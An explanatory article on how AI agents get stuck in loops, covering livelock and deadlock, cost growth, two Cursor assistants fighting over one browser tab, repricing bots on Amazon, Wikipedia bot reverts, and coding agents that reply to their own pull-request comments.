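# Infinite loops between AI agents, and how two assistants get stuck on the same web page

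## What it means for two AI agents to be stuck

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action based on its situation, carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or command line, and reads the result. Two agents that act on each other's outputs can get stuck repeating the same moves, undoing each other's work, or each waiting for the other to go first. For example, two assistants that share a browser tab might each keep opening their own page over the other's.

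People call this an infinite loop, meaning that nothing the agents do will end the run. It continues until it hits a limit, something fails, or a person intervenes.

### One agent, then two

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the manual for a software kit that runs agents on Claude models, describes a single agent's cycle. The software sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, and the model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The software runs the requested tool and passes the result back to the model, which replies again. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, and the software returns that reply as the answer. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes nearly the same steps, but the model can also pass the task to another agent, which is called a handoff, and the cycle then continues with that agent.

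By default, Anthropic's kit sets no limit on turns or spending, so the model decides when the run ends. The context is all the text and images the model receives when it chooses its next action. It grows with each action and observation. An observation is what the agent reads back after acting, such as a screenshot, the text of a page, or an error message.

When a second agent takes the user's place, agent A's message enters agent B's context, and B's reply enters A's. The link can also be indirect. For example, if A edits a web page and B then reads it, the edit enters B's context, and any change B makes to the page in response appears in A's next observation. In both cases there is a feedback path, a route by which an agent's output comes back to it as input.

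An exchange between two agents can continue even when each agent stops properly every time. Suppose A gives its final answer and its run ends. If the software delivers that answer to B as a new message, B starts a run, and B's final answer starts A again. A person in B's place would eventually close the window. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues argue in *Echoing* that people ground and steer a conversation, and that agents talking to each other have nothing equivalent. Across more than 2,500 conversations, they studied a different failure, in which agents drop their roles and mirror their partners, but the lack of a person matters here too.

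A limit on turns, time or spending can stand in for the person by ending a run whatever the model decides. The limit has to cover the whole feedback path, and it is easy to set one that doesn't. In one mode of Anthropic's kit, if a message is waiting when an agent reaches its maximum number of turns, the software starts a new turn for that message and restarts the count. A cap of 30 turns can then apply to each message separately, leaving no cap on the exchange as a whole.

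*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "infinite agentic loop" as a feedback path that keeps triggering models, tools or other agents with no effective limit. The researchers ran an automatic code checker over 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, fewer than one project in a hundred. Fourteen of the faults were conversations between agents with no turn limit. The checker looks only for loops that are visible in the code, and the researchers found seven more that it had missed. Because these are faults in code rather than recorded incidents, they show that a run could go on without end, but not how often one has.

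### Livelock, deadlock and runaway conversation

Programmers had words for two kinds of stuckness long before language models.

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. In its Java programming tutorial, Oracle compares this to two people who meet in a corridor. One steps left to make way and the other steps right, so they are still face to face. Both then switch sides at the same moment and block each other again. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, so neither person has a reason to do anything else.

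In a deadlock, each agent waits for another, so none acts. The same tutorial's page *Deadlock* gives the example of two courteous friends whose rule is that whoever bows must stay down until the other has had a chance to bow back. When they bow at the same moment, neither can get up. Two agents can deadlock in the same way if one holds back a report until it has approval and the other holds back approval until it has the report. A deadlock has other conditions as well, but each side must be holding something the other needs.

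In a runaway conversation, agents keep answering each other after the answers have stopped serving any purpose, like two people on the phone who each keep adding one more goodbye. Neither agent blocks the other or undoes its work, but nothing ends the exchange. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, one conversation went on for nine days.

From outside, agents in a deadlock seem idle, while agents in a livelock seem to be working hard. A deadlock costs almost nothing to run, and the harm is that the work doesn't get done. The distinction is less clear with AI agents, because an agent can "wait" by asking every minute whether the other has finished. If two agents do this to each other, the task is stalled as in a deadlock, but the agents keep adding to the bill as in a livelock.

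Agents also repeat steps when they are doing useful work, so repetition alone doesn't show that they are stuck. In Anthropic's example, an agent that must fix failing tests runs them and sees three failures, reads and edits the code, then runs the tests again and sees them pass. Two agents can also repeat steps usefully. In *Graph with Loops*, an example from the agent-building kit Strands Agents, a writer and a reviewer pass a text back and forth until it meets a quality standard.

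These differ from a livelock because something measurable improves from round to round. In the tests example, the number of failures falls from three to zero, and anyone can check that count. An instruction such as "improve this codebase", which Anthropic gives as an example of a prompt that can run long, provides no such number. A reviewing agent can always find another sentence for the writing agent to fix. Deciding whether the twelfth round of this is progress requires a judgment about meaning. Hou and colleagues left such loops out of their search because a program that only inspects code cannot recognise them.

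### Whether a loop must repeat forever

A short proof shows when an ordinary program is stuck in a loop. If a system is deterministic, its present state completely fixes its next state. If it also has only N possible states and runs for N steps without halting, it has passed through N + 1 states, counting the starting one, so at least one state must have occurred twice. Because that state fixes everything that follows, the system must repeat the same steps back to it forever. The proof also covers two deterministic programs sharing a web page, since the programs and the page together count as one system.

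An agent built on a language model can act differently when it returns to the same screen, for two reasons. First, the model's output is partly random. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws from them, so the same context can lead to different actions. Second, the context grows. At round 50 it holds a record of 49 earlier rounds, so the system is in a different state than it was at round 3, even if the screen looks exactly the same. An agent can read that record, see that the same move has failed nine times, and try something else.

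Randomness in a model's output can break a loop, but experiments give reasons not to count on it. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, its own output for 30 steps at a time. The loops often settled into recognisable patterns. When Kaplanski ran the same starting text twice with no interference, the two runs ended in different patterns about 35% of the time. So randomness had much more influence over which pattern a run ended in than over whether it ended in one. Kaplanski's main setup also kept only the latest 12,000 characters of text, so it dropped the early rounds and lost part of the protection that a growing context would give.

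Something similar happens with two models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, with each model's text becoming the next one's input. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations drifted toward a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. This convergence in style was well short of word-for-word repetition, though Ko and Geiping also cite earlier work in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations became repetitive, and both models continued the repetition once it started. However, the researchers cut replies off at 50 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one) and gave the models no instructions, so the setup differs from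 two assistants working on a task.

### How long an exchange lasts

As a simple model, suppose each round ends the exchange with probability p, independently of earlier rounds. The expected length is then 1/p rounds, and the chance that the exchange is still running after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02, the mean is 50 rounds. Half of all runs end by round 35, but 13% pass round 100. A developer who tries the system ten times and sees it stop each time may well not have seen a run that long.

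The value of p depends heavily on whether one agent can end the exchange alone. Suppose each agent independently tries to stop in 10% of rounds. If either can end the exchange, p is 0.19 and the exchange lasts about 5 rounds on average. If a message from one agent always wakes the other, both must stop in the same round, so p is 0.01 and the average is 100 rounds.

With a constant p, however small, every run ends eventually, but a run can continue forever if the chance of ending shrinks fast enough as the exchange goes on. Suppose the chance is 1/(n+1)² in round n, which is a quarter in the first round, a ninth in the second and a sixteenth in the third. The chance of surviving n rounds is then (3/4)(8/9)(15/16)…, which simplifies to (n+2)/(2(n+1)). This falls toward one half as n grows, so half of all runs never end. Nearly all the runs that do end stop early, and a run that has passed round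 10 has an 11 in 12 chance of never stopping.

In an intermediate case, the chance of ending in round n is 1/(n+1). Every run ends, but some last so long that the mean length is infinite.

| Chance of ending in round n | Still running after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 82% | 13% | 2 in a billion | 50 rounds |
| 1/(n+1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | infinite |
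| 1/(n+1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | infinite |

It is uncertain which row real agents resemble. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, models keep up a repetition once it has started, which suggests that their chance of stopping shrinks as the loop continues. A model that notices the repetition and gives up would have a growing chance of stopping. The experiments above tracked how the text changed, and none of them measured how likely an agent was to stop.

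### What a long exchange costs

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent normally rereads the whole history at every turn. If each turn adds m tokens, the agents read m tokens on the first turn, 2m on the second, and m·n(n+1)/2 in total over n turns. Doubling the number of turns therefore roughly quadruples the reading. In a thousand turns of 200 tokens each, the agents produce 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, but read about 100 million.

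Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $4 per million input tokens for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, so that reading costs about $400. With caching, the provider stores the part of the prompt that it has already processed and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. This brings the reading down to about $20, plus a few dollars for storing new text and writing the replies. The stored text lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. Two agents that answer each other's emails every twenty minutes would miss the discount unless the developer had paid extra for storage that lasts an hour.

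Even with the discount, rereading can make up most of the bill. *expensively quadratic*, by exe.dev, which makes a coding agent, breaks down the cost of one ordinary conversation, which came to $12.93. Cached reads made up half the cost by 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. The calculations assume that a cached read costs a tenth as much as fresh input. Opus 5.5 now charges a twentieth, so cached reads should reach half the cost later in the conversation, but the bill still grows in the same way.

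Agents that work on web pages read far more than 200 tokens a turn. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average page at about 2,500. If every turn adds a page, the agents fill a context of a million tokens, the most that Anthropic's larger current models accept, after 400 turns. By then they have read about 200 million tokens in total. A full context could end the run, but many systems now use compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing older turns with a summary that the model writes. The run then continues with a shorter context, and from there the cost rises roughly in line with the number of turns. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit instructions from early in the conversation. It may also omit the record of what the agents have already tried.

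## Two assistants sharing one browser tab

Two agents sharing one browser tab can get stuck if each needs a different page. Neither keeps control of the tab, because an agent looks at a page and thinks for several seconds before acting, and the other can change the page in that time.

### From looking to clicking

An agent observes a web page as a screenshot, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields, or both. Playwright, a toolkit for controlling browsers, offers agents one tool that captures the outline and others that open an address, click, type or fill in a form. Some agents click by naming an element from the outline, such as the Save button, while others give a point on the screen, such as 300 pixels from the left and 200 from the top.

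The model needs time to read the observation and choose an action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap between observation and action for an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a standard test set for computer-using agents. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. For browser agents, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds.

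The agent sees nothing while it decides what to do, and the page can keep changing. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers give outside programs no general way to freeze a page during this time. An observation is stale if it no longer matches the page when the agent acts on it.

Stale observations are common even when an agent is the only one using the machine. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary agent on 100 OSWorld tasks and found that 17.4% of its steps were actions that were valid when the model chose them but not when they reached the screen.

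### The Cursor report

Cursor is a code editor whose AI agents can open a browser to check the web application they are working on. In *Agents use the same browser tab, which creates a conflict*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes asking one agent to examine page1.html and another, in a separate chat, to examine page2.html. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 in a version of Cursor dated 8 February 2026.

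Both agents used the same tab. While one was examining page1.html, the other opened page2.html in its place. The first agent saw that its page was gone and navigated back. The second then did the same, and they could interfere with each other "for a long time".

A member of Cursor's staff replied that this was a known limitation. Agents running in parallel shared one browser, "so they end up fighting over the active tab". The staff member suggested having the agents take turns, or giving one of them work that didn't need a browser. The user had already tried asking for a new tab, which helped only sometimes. The staff member agreed that such instructions were not fully reliable, because the problem came from how Cursor was built. The user then said that asking agents to use a new browser and lock it against the others also worked only sometimes.

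The staff member didn't explain why a new tab often fails to help, but the phrase "active tab" suggests a reason. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a set of desktop and web agents, lists the active tab as part of the context in which a web agent's actions run. If Cursor likewise sent every command to the active tab, a new tab would become active for both agents, and they would keep interfering with each other there.

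A Linux user who ran several sessions at once made a related request in *Browser should be agent session-specific*. Staff again confirmed that the sessions shared a browser and could interfere with each other.

Cursor has confirmed the fault and its cause, but the evidence is a bug report rather than an experiment. The user gave no log, no count of how often control of the page switched between the assistants, and no figure for "a long time". How the runs ended is also unknown. The user said they could still use Cursor despite the problem.

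### Reports from other products

Users and developers of other browser tools describe similar problems. An issue filed against Vercel's agent-browser tool is titled "Multiple agents running agent-browser appear to hijack each other". A later request to the same project, *CDP BrowserContext support for cookie-isolated parallel sessions*, traces that issue to agents sharing one running copy of Chrome.

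In June 2026 leeguooooo (2026), the developer of the tool chrome-use, fixed a fault of this kind. Each agent's session had been tracking every tab in the browser, including those belonging to the user or other agents. One agent was working through a US tax form when another opened some tabs, and the first agent's session lost track of the form. The fault could also send commands to the wrong page.

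One agent can disrupt another without being disrupted itself. *Two browser systems in simultaneous use*, an issue by ajv009, describes a recorded session of a tool for moving websites to a new system. Background agents kept navigating a browser while the main agent was comparing screenshots, so some screenshots showed the wrong page. ajv009 also counted 195 calls in that session that waited a moment and then took another screenshot. The issue does not establish whether the two browser tools shared one copy of Chrome, so the diagnosis is less certain than Cursor's.

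According to dgutierrez1, in *concurrent-playwright-mcp*, Playwright's own software for agents uses a single shared browser context by default, so two agents that navigate at once overwrite each other's page. The developer makes an alternative to that software and so has a reason to stress the problem.

None of these accounts describes the back-and-forth as clearly as the Cursor user does, and nobody seems to have published a controlled test of it. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tests parallel agents, but in a setup that rules out the back-and-forth. Each agent gets a separate desktop with its own cursor and keyboard focus, so that the agents can't disrupt each other's clicks and keystrokes.

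*CoAgent* (2026) set out to compare ways of coordinating agents, but no two tasks in the two existing test suites it used competed for the same thing. The researchers therefore took five tasks from each suite and wrote a conflicting task for a second agent to go with each one. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) calls for a test of how agents behave without coordination, which would show which failures occur most often. Until someone runs such a test, any estimate of how often the shared-tab loop occurs is a guess.

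Developers' own tests don't settle the question either. After the fix to chrome-use, leeguooooo ran five agents that opened and closed tabs at the same time, and none ended up on another's tab. This result supports the fix but doesn't measure the original problem. In *Concurrent agents*, AdityaAngajala tried to reproduce a conflict in pup, a browser tool, by having two agents open different websites in the same session. Pup accepted both requests, but a separate fault stopped it from opening any window.

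### The cycle, step by step

The trace below reconstructs how the Cursor loop could run if each agent takes six seconds to choose an action, agent B starts three seconds after agent A, every tool result includes the current page, and reloading a page erases whatever the agent has done there.

| Seconds | Agent | Does | Sees | Infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Opens page1 | page1 | Ready to start |
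| 3 | B | Opens page2 | page2 | Ready to start |
| 6 | A | Clicks a button from page1 | An error, and page2 | The page has changed, so go back |
| 9 | B | Clicks the first button on page2 | page2, updated | That worked, so go on |
| 12 | A | Opens page1 again | page1 | Ready to start again |
| 15 | B | Clicks the next button from page2 | An error, and page1 | The page has changed, so go back |
| 18 | A | Clicks the first button on page1 | page1, updated | That worked, so go on |
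| 21 | B | Opens page2 again | page2 | Ready to start again |
| 24 | A | Clicks the next button from page1 | An error, and page2 | The page has changed, so go back |
| 27 | B | Clicks the first button on page2 | page2, updated | That worked, so go on |
| 30 | A | Opens page1 again | page1 | Ready to start again |

At 30 seconds, the agents and the tab are in the same state as at 12 seconds, except that each agent's context is longer. Each agent makes one click before the other takes the tab back. If the pages kept the results of those clicks, both agents would finish slowly. But reloading clears the results, so the agents are in a livelock, and an agent that needs two clicks in a row never finishes.

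Every inference in the table is reasonable. A web page can change because of a redirect, a mistaken click or an automatic reload, and going back is a good response to all three. It also appears to work, since the agent requests page1 and gets page1. But when A goes back to its page, B sees another unexpected change.

Real agents would not act at such regular intervals. With gaps of 3 to 13 seconds between actions, one agent will sometimes click several times before the other acts. Either agent might also notice the repetition in its context and try something else, but the Cursor user's agents evidently did not do so soon enough to spare the user a long wait.

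### Wrong clicks, missing buttons and lost text

An error is fairly lucky, because the agent at least learns that something has changed. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases in which a page changed between the agent's observation and its action. They built the pages for nine cases and used real websites for the other five. No second agent was involved, but an agent can't tell whether another agent or something else changed the page while it was deciding what to do.

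Seven of the ten agents failed every case. They clicked at points on the screen, so a click meant for an article could land on a subscription button that had since appeared in the same place. Su and colleagues give another example from a colour-matching game. An agent chose a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds before its click. The click would have landed on an orange square if the researchers' software had not cancelled it.

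The other three agents clicked by naming an element, so if the element was gone, the click usually failed instead of hitting something else. But they still made mistakes when the button stayed the same and the information beside it changed. In one case, an agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was thinking.

Naming an element may protect agents less on a shared tab than it did in these tests. Page1 and page2 could easily be two screens of the same application, each with a Save button. An agent that asks for "Save" while the tab shows the wrong page would then find a button, save the other agent's unfinished work, and receive a normal confirmation.

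An agent tends to retry when an element it needs has vanished from the page. Jiang and colleagues describe how retrying can trap even a single agent. A website issues a one-time login code, the code expires while the agent is thinking, and the website sends the agent back to try again. If the agent always takes longer than the code lasts, it can repeat this forever. On a shared tab, the other agent can also interrupt an attempt by navigating away, and the next attempt is just as likely to be interrupted.

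Telling an agent to be careful doesn't seem to help much. Jiang and colleagues added a warning about page changes to one agent's instructions and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent still made the error at least once in every case, and the warning did not shorten the time between when it looked at the page and when it acted.

Forms are worse, because a reload often erases what the agent has typed. Suppose A has filled in four of ten fields when B opens page2. A navigates back, finds an empty form and has to start over. A might instead rely on its context, which records that it has filled in the first four fields, and continue from the fifth. It would then submit the form with the first four blank.

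Typed text can end up in the wrong place because keystrokes go to whichever field or window has the focus, meaning it is set to receive input. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of agents on office software, an agent working alone copied data from an Excel spreadsheet to paste into Word. The switch between programs failed, and the agent pasted the data back into the spreadsheet without checking which window was active. With two agents on one screen, if B clicks in a search box while A is typing an address, the rest of the address goes into the search box.

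### How many steps a task takes

The ten-field form shows why disturbances delay some tasks much more than others. Suppose a task needs k undisturbed steps in a row, a disturbance sends the agent back to the beginning, and each step is undisturbed with probability r, independently of the others. Let E(k) be the expected number of steps the agent takes before it succeeds.

To get k undisturbed steps in a row, the agent must first get k − 1, which takes E(k − 1) steps on average, and then take one more. With probability 1 − r something disturbs that extra step and the agent starts again. So

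E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − r)E(k),

which rearranges to E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/r. Since E(0) = 0, the result is the sum 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^k, or

E(k) = (1 − r^k) / ((1 − r)r^k).

With r = 0.5 and k = 5, the sum is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 steps. With k = 10, it is 2,046. The times in the table use Xu's average of 6.51 seconds per step.

| Chance that a step is undisturbed | 5 steps in a row | 10 steps in a row |
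|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps, 45 seconds | 19 steps, 2 minutes |
| 0.5 | 62 steps, 7 minutes | 2,046 steps, 3.7 hours |
| 0.25 | 1,364 steps, 2.5 hours | 1.4 million steps, 105 days |

The wait therefore grows much faster than the length of the task. At r = 0.5, each extra step roughly doubles the wait.

The conflict ends when one agent finishes, because the other then has the tab to itself. When r = 0.5, an agent that needs three steps in a row finishes after 14 steps on average. A conflict between a short task and a long one therefore usually resolves without intervention, but two agents filling in long forms can block each other for hours.

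The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that steps are disturbed independently. In the trace, each agent repeatedly opens its page, makes one successful click and then makes one that fails, so two steps in three are undisturbed. With r = 2/3, the formula gives about 20 steps for a five-step task. The task never finishes, however, because the disturbance always arrives before the agent can complete a third step in a row. More generally, a k-step task never finishes if strict alternation interrupts every visit before its kth step, however high the share of undisturbed steps.

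Clumped disturbances have the opposite effect. If B spends two minutes reading a long page and then makes a burst of clicks, A gets a long quiet stretch and may finish well ahead of the formula's estimate. Nobody has measured the pattern for real pairs of agents, so the table's figures illustrate how fast the wait can grow and are not forecasts.

### What keeps the loop going

The loop depends on four conditions at once, and the most obvious is the shared tab. If each agent has its own tab, and the software sends each command to a particular tab instead of the active one, neither agent can replace the other's page. Chrome DevTools' *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 151)* announces an experimental option of this kind. But the request to the agent-browser project notes that separate tabs in one ordinary browser session still share cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. If two agents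 log in to the same website with different accounts, the second login overwrites the first. The documentation of Browser Use, another agent toolkit, warns that agents "might conflict each other" even in an example that gives each agent its own browser.

The agents must also need incompatible things. Two agents that only read page1.html could share a tab with little trouble. But if one needs page1.html and the other needs page2.html, the tab can't show both at once, so any step that helps one agent hurts the other.

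Stale observations matter because they give each agent time to interrupt the other. If A could look, think and click within a hundredth of a second, it could fill in the whole form before B's page had loaded. Jiang and colleagues built a check that runs just before each action and cancels it if the page has changed since the agent looked. The check prevented every error in their 14 cases and cut the risky gap to about 0.13 seconds. On a shared tab, it would stop A from clicking the wrong button, but A would still have to go back to page1, so the loop would continue. Su and colleagues' software can also interrupt the model and make it start thinking again from the current screen. They acknowledge that this doesn't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can think.

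Finally, neither agent can tell who changed the page. In AdityaAngajala's report on pup, even the software's log mixed two agents' actions without distinguishing them, so when a screenshot request failed, there was no way to tell whose it was. If A's next observation included a note that another agent had opened page2 nine seconds earlier, A would have a reason to wait or find another tab. But B would need to respond differently, because if both agents waited, the livelock would become a deadlock.

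## Programs that react to each other's changes on a page

Two agents with separate browsers can't take over each other's tabs, but they can still get into a loop if they react to each other's changes to a website. Simple programs without language models have gotten into such loops for years, and their loops are easier to follow because each program applies a fixed rule.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

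*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of Eisen's biology lab tried to buy the out-of-print book *The Making of a Fly*. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies for more than $1.7 million each. The next day, each new copy cost nearly $2.8 million.

Eisen kept watching the page and worked out the sellers' rules from their prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

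Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered, so it needed to charge well above its rival's price. Either rule would be reasonable if the other seller's price stayed fixed, but together they multiply bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. The table shows how a starting price of $100 changes under the two rules.

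| Round | Profnath's price | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | $100.00 |
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
| 3 | $160.62 | $204.08 |
| 10 | $849 | $1,078 |
| 52 | $18.4 million | $23.4 million |

If one program sets its price at a times its rival's, and the rival then sets its own at b times that, a starting price P becomes P(ab)^n after n rounds. The price grows if ab is greater than 1, falls if ab is less than 1, and stays the same if ab is 1. Profnath set its price below bordeebook's every day, yet the price still rose because bordeebook's markup exceeded the roughly 0.17% needed to offset the cut. If both sellers had used profnath's factor, the price would have halved about every 204 rounds.

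Eisen's factors fit the later prices closely. By the end of the second day, bordeebook's copy cost $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at those factors give $23.7 million, which matches its peak on 18 April. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen took this to mean somebody had noticed. Lowering the prices would not have ended the loop by itself. Under the same two rules, at one round a day, bordeebook's price would have passed its old peak again in 51 days.

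### Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia's bots are programs that make routine edits, such as repairing links or removing vandalism. A revert restores an earlier version of an article, undoing someone else's changes. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) looked for reverts between bots in 13 language editions over roughly the encyclopedia's first ten years, and identified 1,549 bots.

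On the English Wikipedia, each bot had reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with an average of 3 for reverts between humans. The bot average was 24 in the German edition and 185 in the Portuguese. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years, typically with about a month between reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to work together may end up in "continuous disagreement".

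The researchers also cautioned that the high number of reverts by bots doesn't mean bots are more prone to conflict than people, because bots make far more edits and a smaller share of those edits are reverts. Most of the apparent disagreement was between bots that maintained links between language editions. A central database took over that job in 2013, and the researchers believed that the conflict had since ended.

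In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) doubted that most reverts between bots were conflicts. They collected 924,945 of these reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 in articles. For 93.9% of the reverts in articles, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that article. Half came more than 62 days after the edit they undid.

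Geiger and Halfaker then examined individual cases and used the short notes that bots leave with their edits to sort the rest. Two maintenance tasks, updating links between language editions and repairing redirects, accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Their best estimate was that 0.5% were real conflicts, and their most cautious estimate was at most 4%.

A redirect is a page that sends readers to an article's current title. In one case, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor restored the old title, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This counted as one bot reverting another, although both bots were only following changes that people had made.

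The largest set of reverts was also planned. Over 20 days in March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots. It was removing links that the new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's committee for approving bots had authorised the job.

The two studies also disagree about how often bots reverted each other in return, partly because they measured it differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the encyclopedia and found that in 46% of pairs on the English Wikipedia, each bot had reverted the other at least once. Geiger and Halfaker looked for cases where a bot reverted the other in return on the same article. Two bots that tidy thousands of pages can easily undo each other's work on different pages without either responding to the other.

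A few cases were real loops. FrescoBot shortened certain links in Wikipedia's lists of mathematical topics, and Mathbot's daily update put the longer form back. This happened 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until someone noticed and Mathbot's developer fixed it. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II looped much faster. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead links, but because of a bug it deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots reverted each other 41 times in four days on one article, and 396 times across 15 pages.

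Repeated reverts therefore don't prove there is a loop. A better test is whether each program's change causes the other's next one. If Mathbot had stopped, FrescoBot would have shortened the remaining links and then had nothing left to fix. DarknessBot, by contrast, would still have updated the redirect whenever someone renamed the article, even if Xqbot had stopped.

The time between edits is a useful clue that programs are fighting, since most reverts in the fights Geiger and Halfaker identified came within minutes to days. But it would not help much in detecting Mathbot's loop with FrescoBot, which ran only every month or two. Edit labels can also mislead, as when CyberBot II deleted references in edits it labelled as rescuing sources.

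### Agents that answer each other's comments

The best-documented place where agents built on language models interact is the pull request, a page where a programmer proposes a change to shared code and others comment on it, usually on the website GitHub. Coding agents now write pull requests, and other agents review them.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found that agents had reviewed 248,641 of 2.8 million pull requests written by agents. In 45,269 of these agent-reviewed pull requests, the writer and a reviewer were different products. Such cases rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. For pairs of different products, the median wait for the first review was 1.2 minutes. A round that took Mathbot and FrescoBot a month or more could therefore take two coding agents a few minutes.

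The counts don't show how many exchanges became loops, and people may have read and commented on these pages too. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of popular code projects, found that agents were the only reviewers of 59% of the agent-written pull requests that received any recorded review.

A single program can also get stuck in a loop by reacting to its own comments. In *[openjdk bot] keep adding duplicated message in PR* (Holmes, 2020), a programmer asks why a bot for the OpenJDK software project keeps posting the same message on a pull request. The message thanked the bot for commenting and asked it to accept the project's terms of use, apparently because the bot was treating each of its own messages as a comment from a new contributor. Holmes, who worked at Oracle, replied that colleagues had also noticed "the bots talking to themselves".

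Coding agents can make the same mistake. Mercer, in *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?*, describes a bug report from August 2026 about Anthropic's coding agent. While watching pull requests for feedback, Claude Code dealt with a reviewer's comment and posted a reply, then received its own reply as new feedback and tried to address it. The user saw this four times in one session. Mercer's account is secondhand and appears on the blog of a company that sells tools for agents. Mercer attributes the loop to Claude Code posting through the user's GitHub account, so the author's name doesn't show whether a comment came from the person or the agent. Mercer suggests looking for the label that Claude Code adds to the end of its replies.

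Some developers prevent these loops by having their agents ignore comments from bots. Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, does this by default. Its documentation describes the loop that could otherwise occur, in which a review bot comments, Devin changes the code, the bot comments on the new code, and so on indefinitely. Customers can instead have Devin respond to all bots or only to chosen ones.

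But ignoring bots also means ignoring useful reviews. Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026) announced that Devin could automatically fix problems found by its own review agent and by other review bots. Cognition reported that this greatly increased its spending on tokens but left its code with far fewer bugs. Devin always ignores the message that its review agent posts when it finds no problems, so the exchange can end, but only if the review agent eventually finds nothing more to fix.

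Devin could still get stuck in a loop under its default setting. It always responds to comments reporting that code has failed a lint check, an automatic check for style and simple errors. If it can't fix the code to pass the check, the same error report could keep triggering it.

Filters like these also depend on recognising which accounts belong to bots. Cursor's automations, which start an agent when something happens on a pull request, ignore comments from bots too. According to a reply in *Automations*, a thread on Cursor's forum, this is partly to stop one automation from setting off another. The reply suggests that people who want an agent to act on a bot's review could use a small program to repost the request through a person's account. Because the request then comes from a person's account, the automation will run, but the filter will no longer protect it against a loop.

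As on Wikipedia, repeated comments on a page may have a cause other than a loop. *How I Debugged My Own Spam* describes an agent that left eight unwanted comments on a pull request. Two sessions of the agent had checked at almost the same moment whether anyone had already requested a review. Neither could yet see the other's request, so both posted one. This was duplication caused by stale observations rather than a loop, because neither session was responding to the other.

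### Assistants that share a document or record

Programs can also trigger each other by changing documents and business records. According to Notion's *What are Custom Agents?*, its note-taking and database software lets users set an agent to run whenever someone creates or updates a page.

Suppose one agent rewrites a customer record's summary whenever the record changes, and another updates a list of next steps whenever the record changes. If edits by agents count as changes, each agent's edit triggers the other, even though they edit different parts of the page and their edits don't conflict. This example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no published report of two Notion agents doing this. Notion's *Best practices for creating and optimizing a Custom Agent* advises users to choose specific triggers instead of running an agent on every update, though the reason it gives is to avoid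 wasted runs. To avoid the loop, the first agent could run only when someone changes the customer's order, a field that neither agent edits.

TJL, an employee of the business software company ServiceNow, says a key challenge in designing agents is preventing them from repeatedly triggering themselves. Customers pay for each run, even if it achieves nothing.

The AI Village, a public experiment run by the research group AI Digest, offers a longer record of agents working together. The agents share a goal, and each has its own computer and can use a group chat, email and Google Docs. In 2025 they wasted a great deal of work on shared documents, mostly because they couldn't open them. AI Digest reports that the agents kept creating planning documents and spreadsheets, but their teammates got "Page Not Found" errors. An organiser eventually told them to stop using Google Docs to share and record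 things. The repetition came from this lack of access rather than from agents reacting to each other's changes, which they couldn't see.

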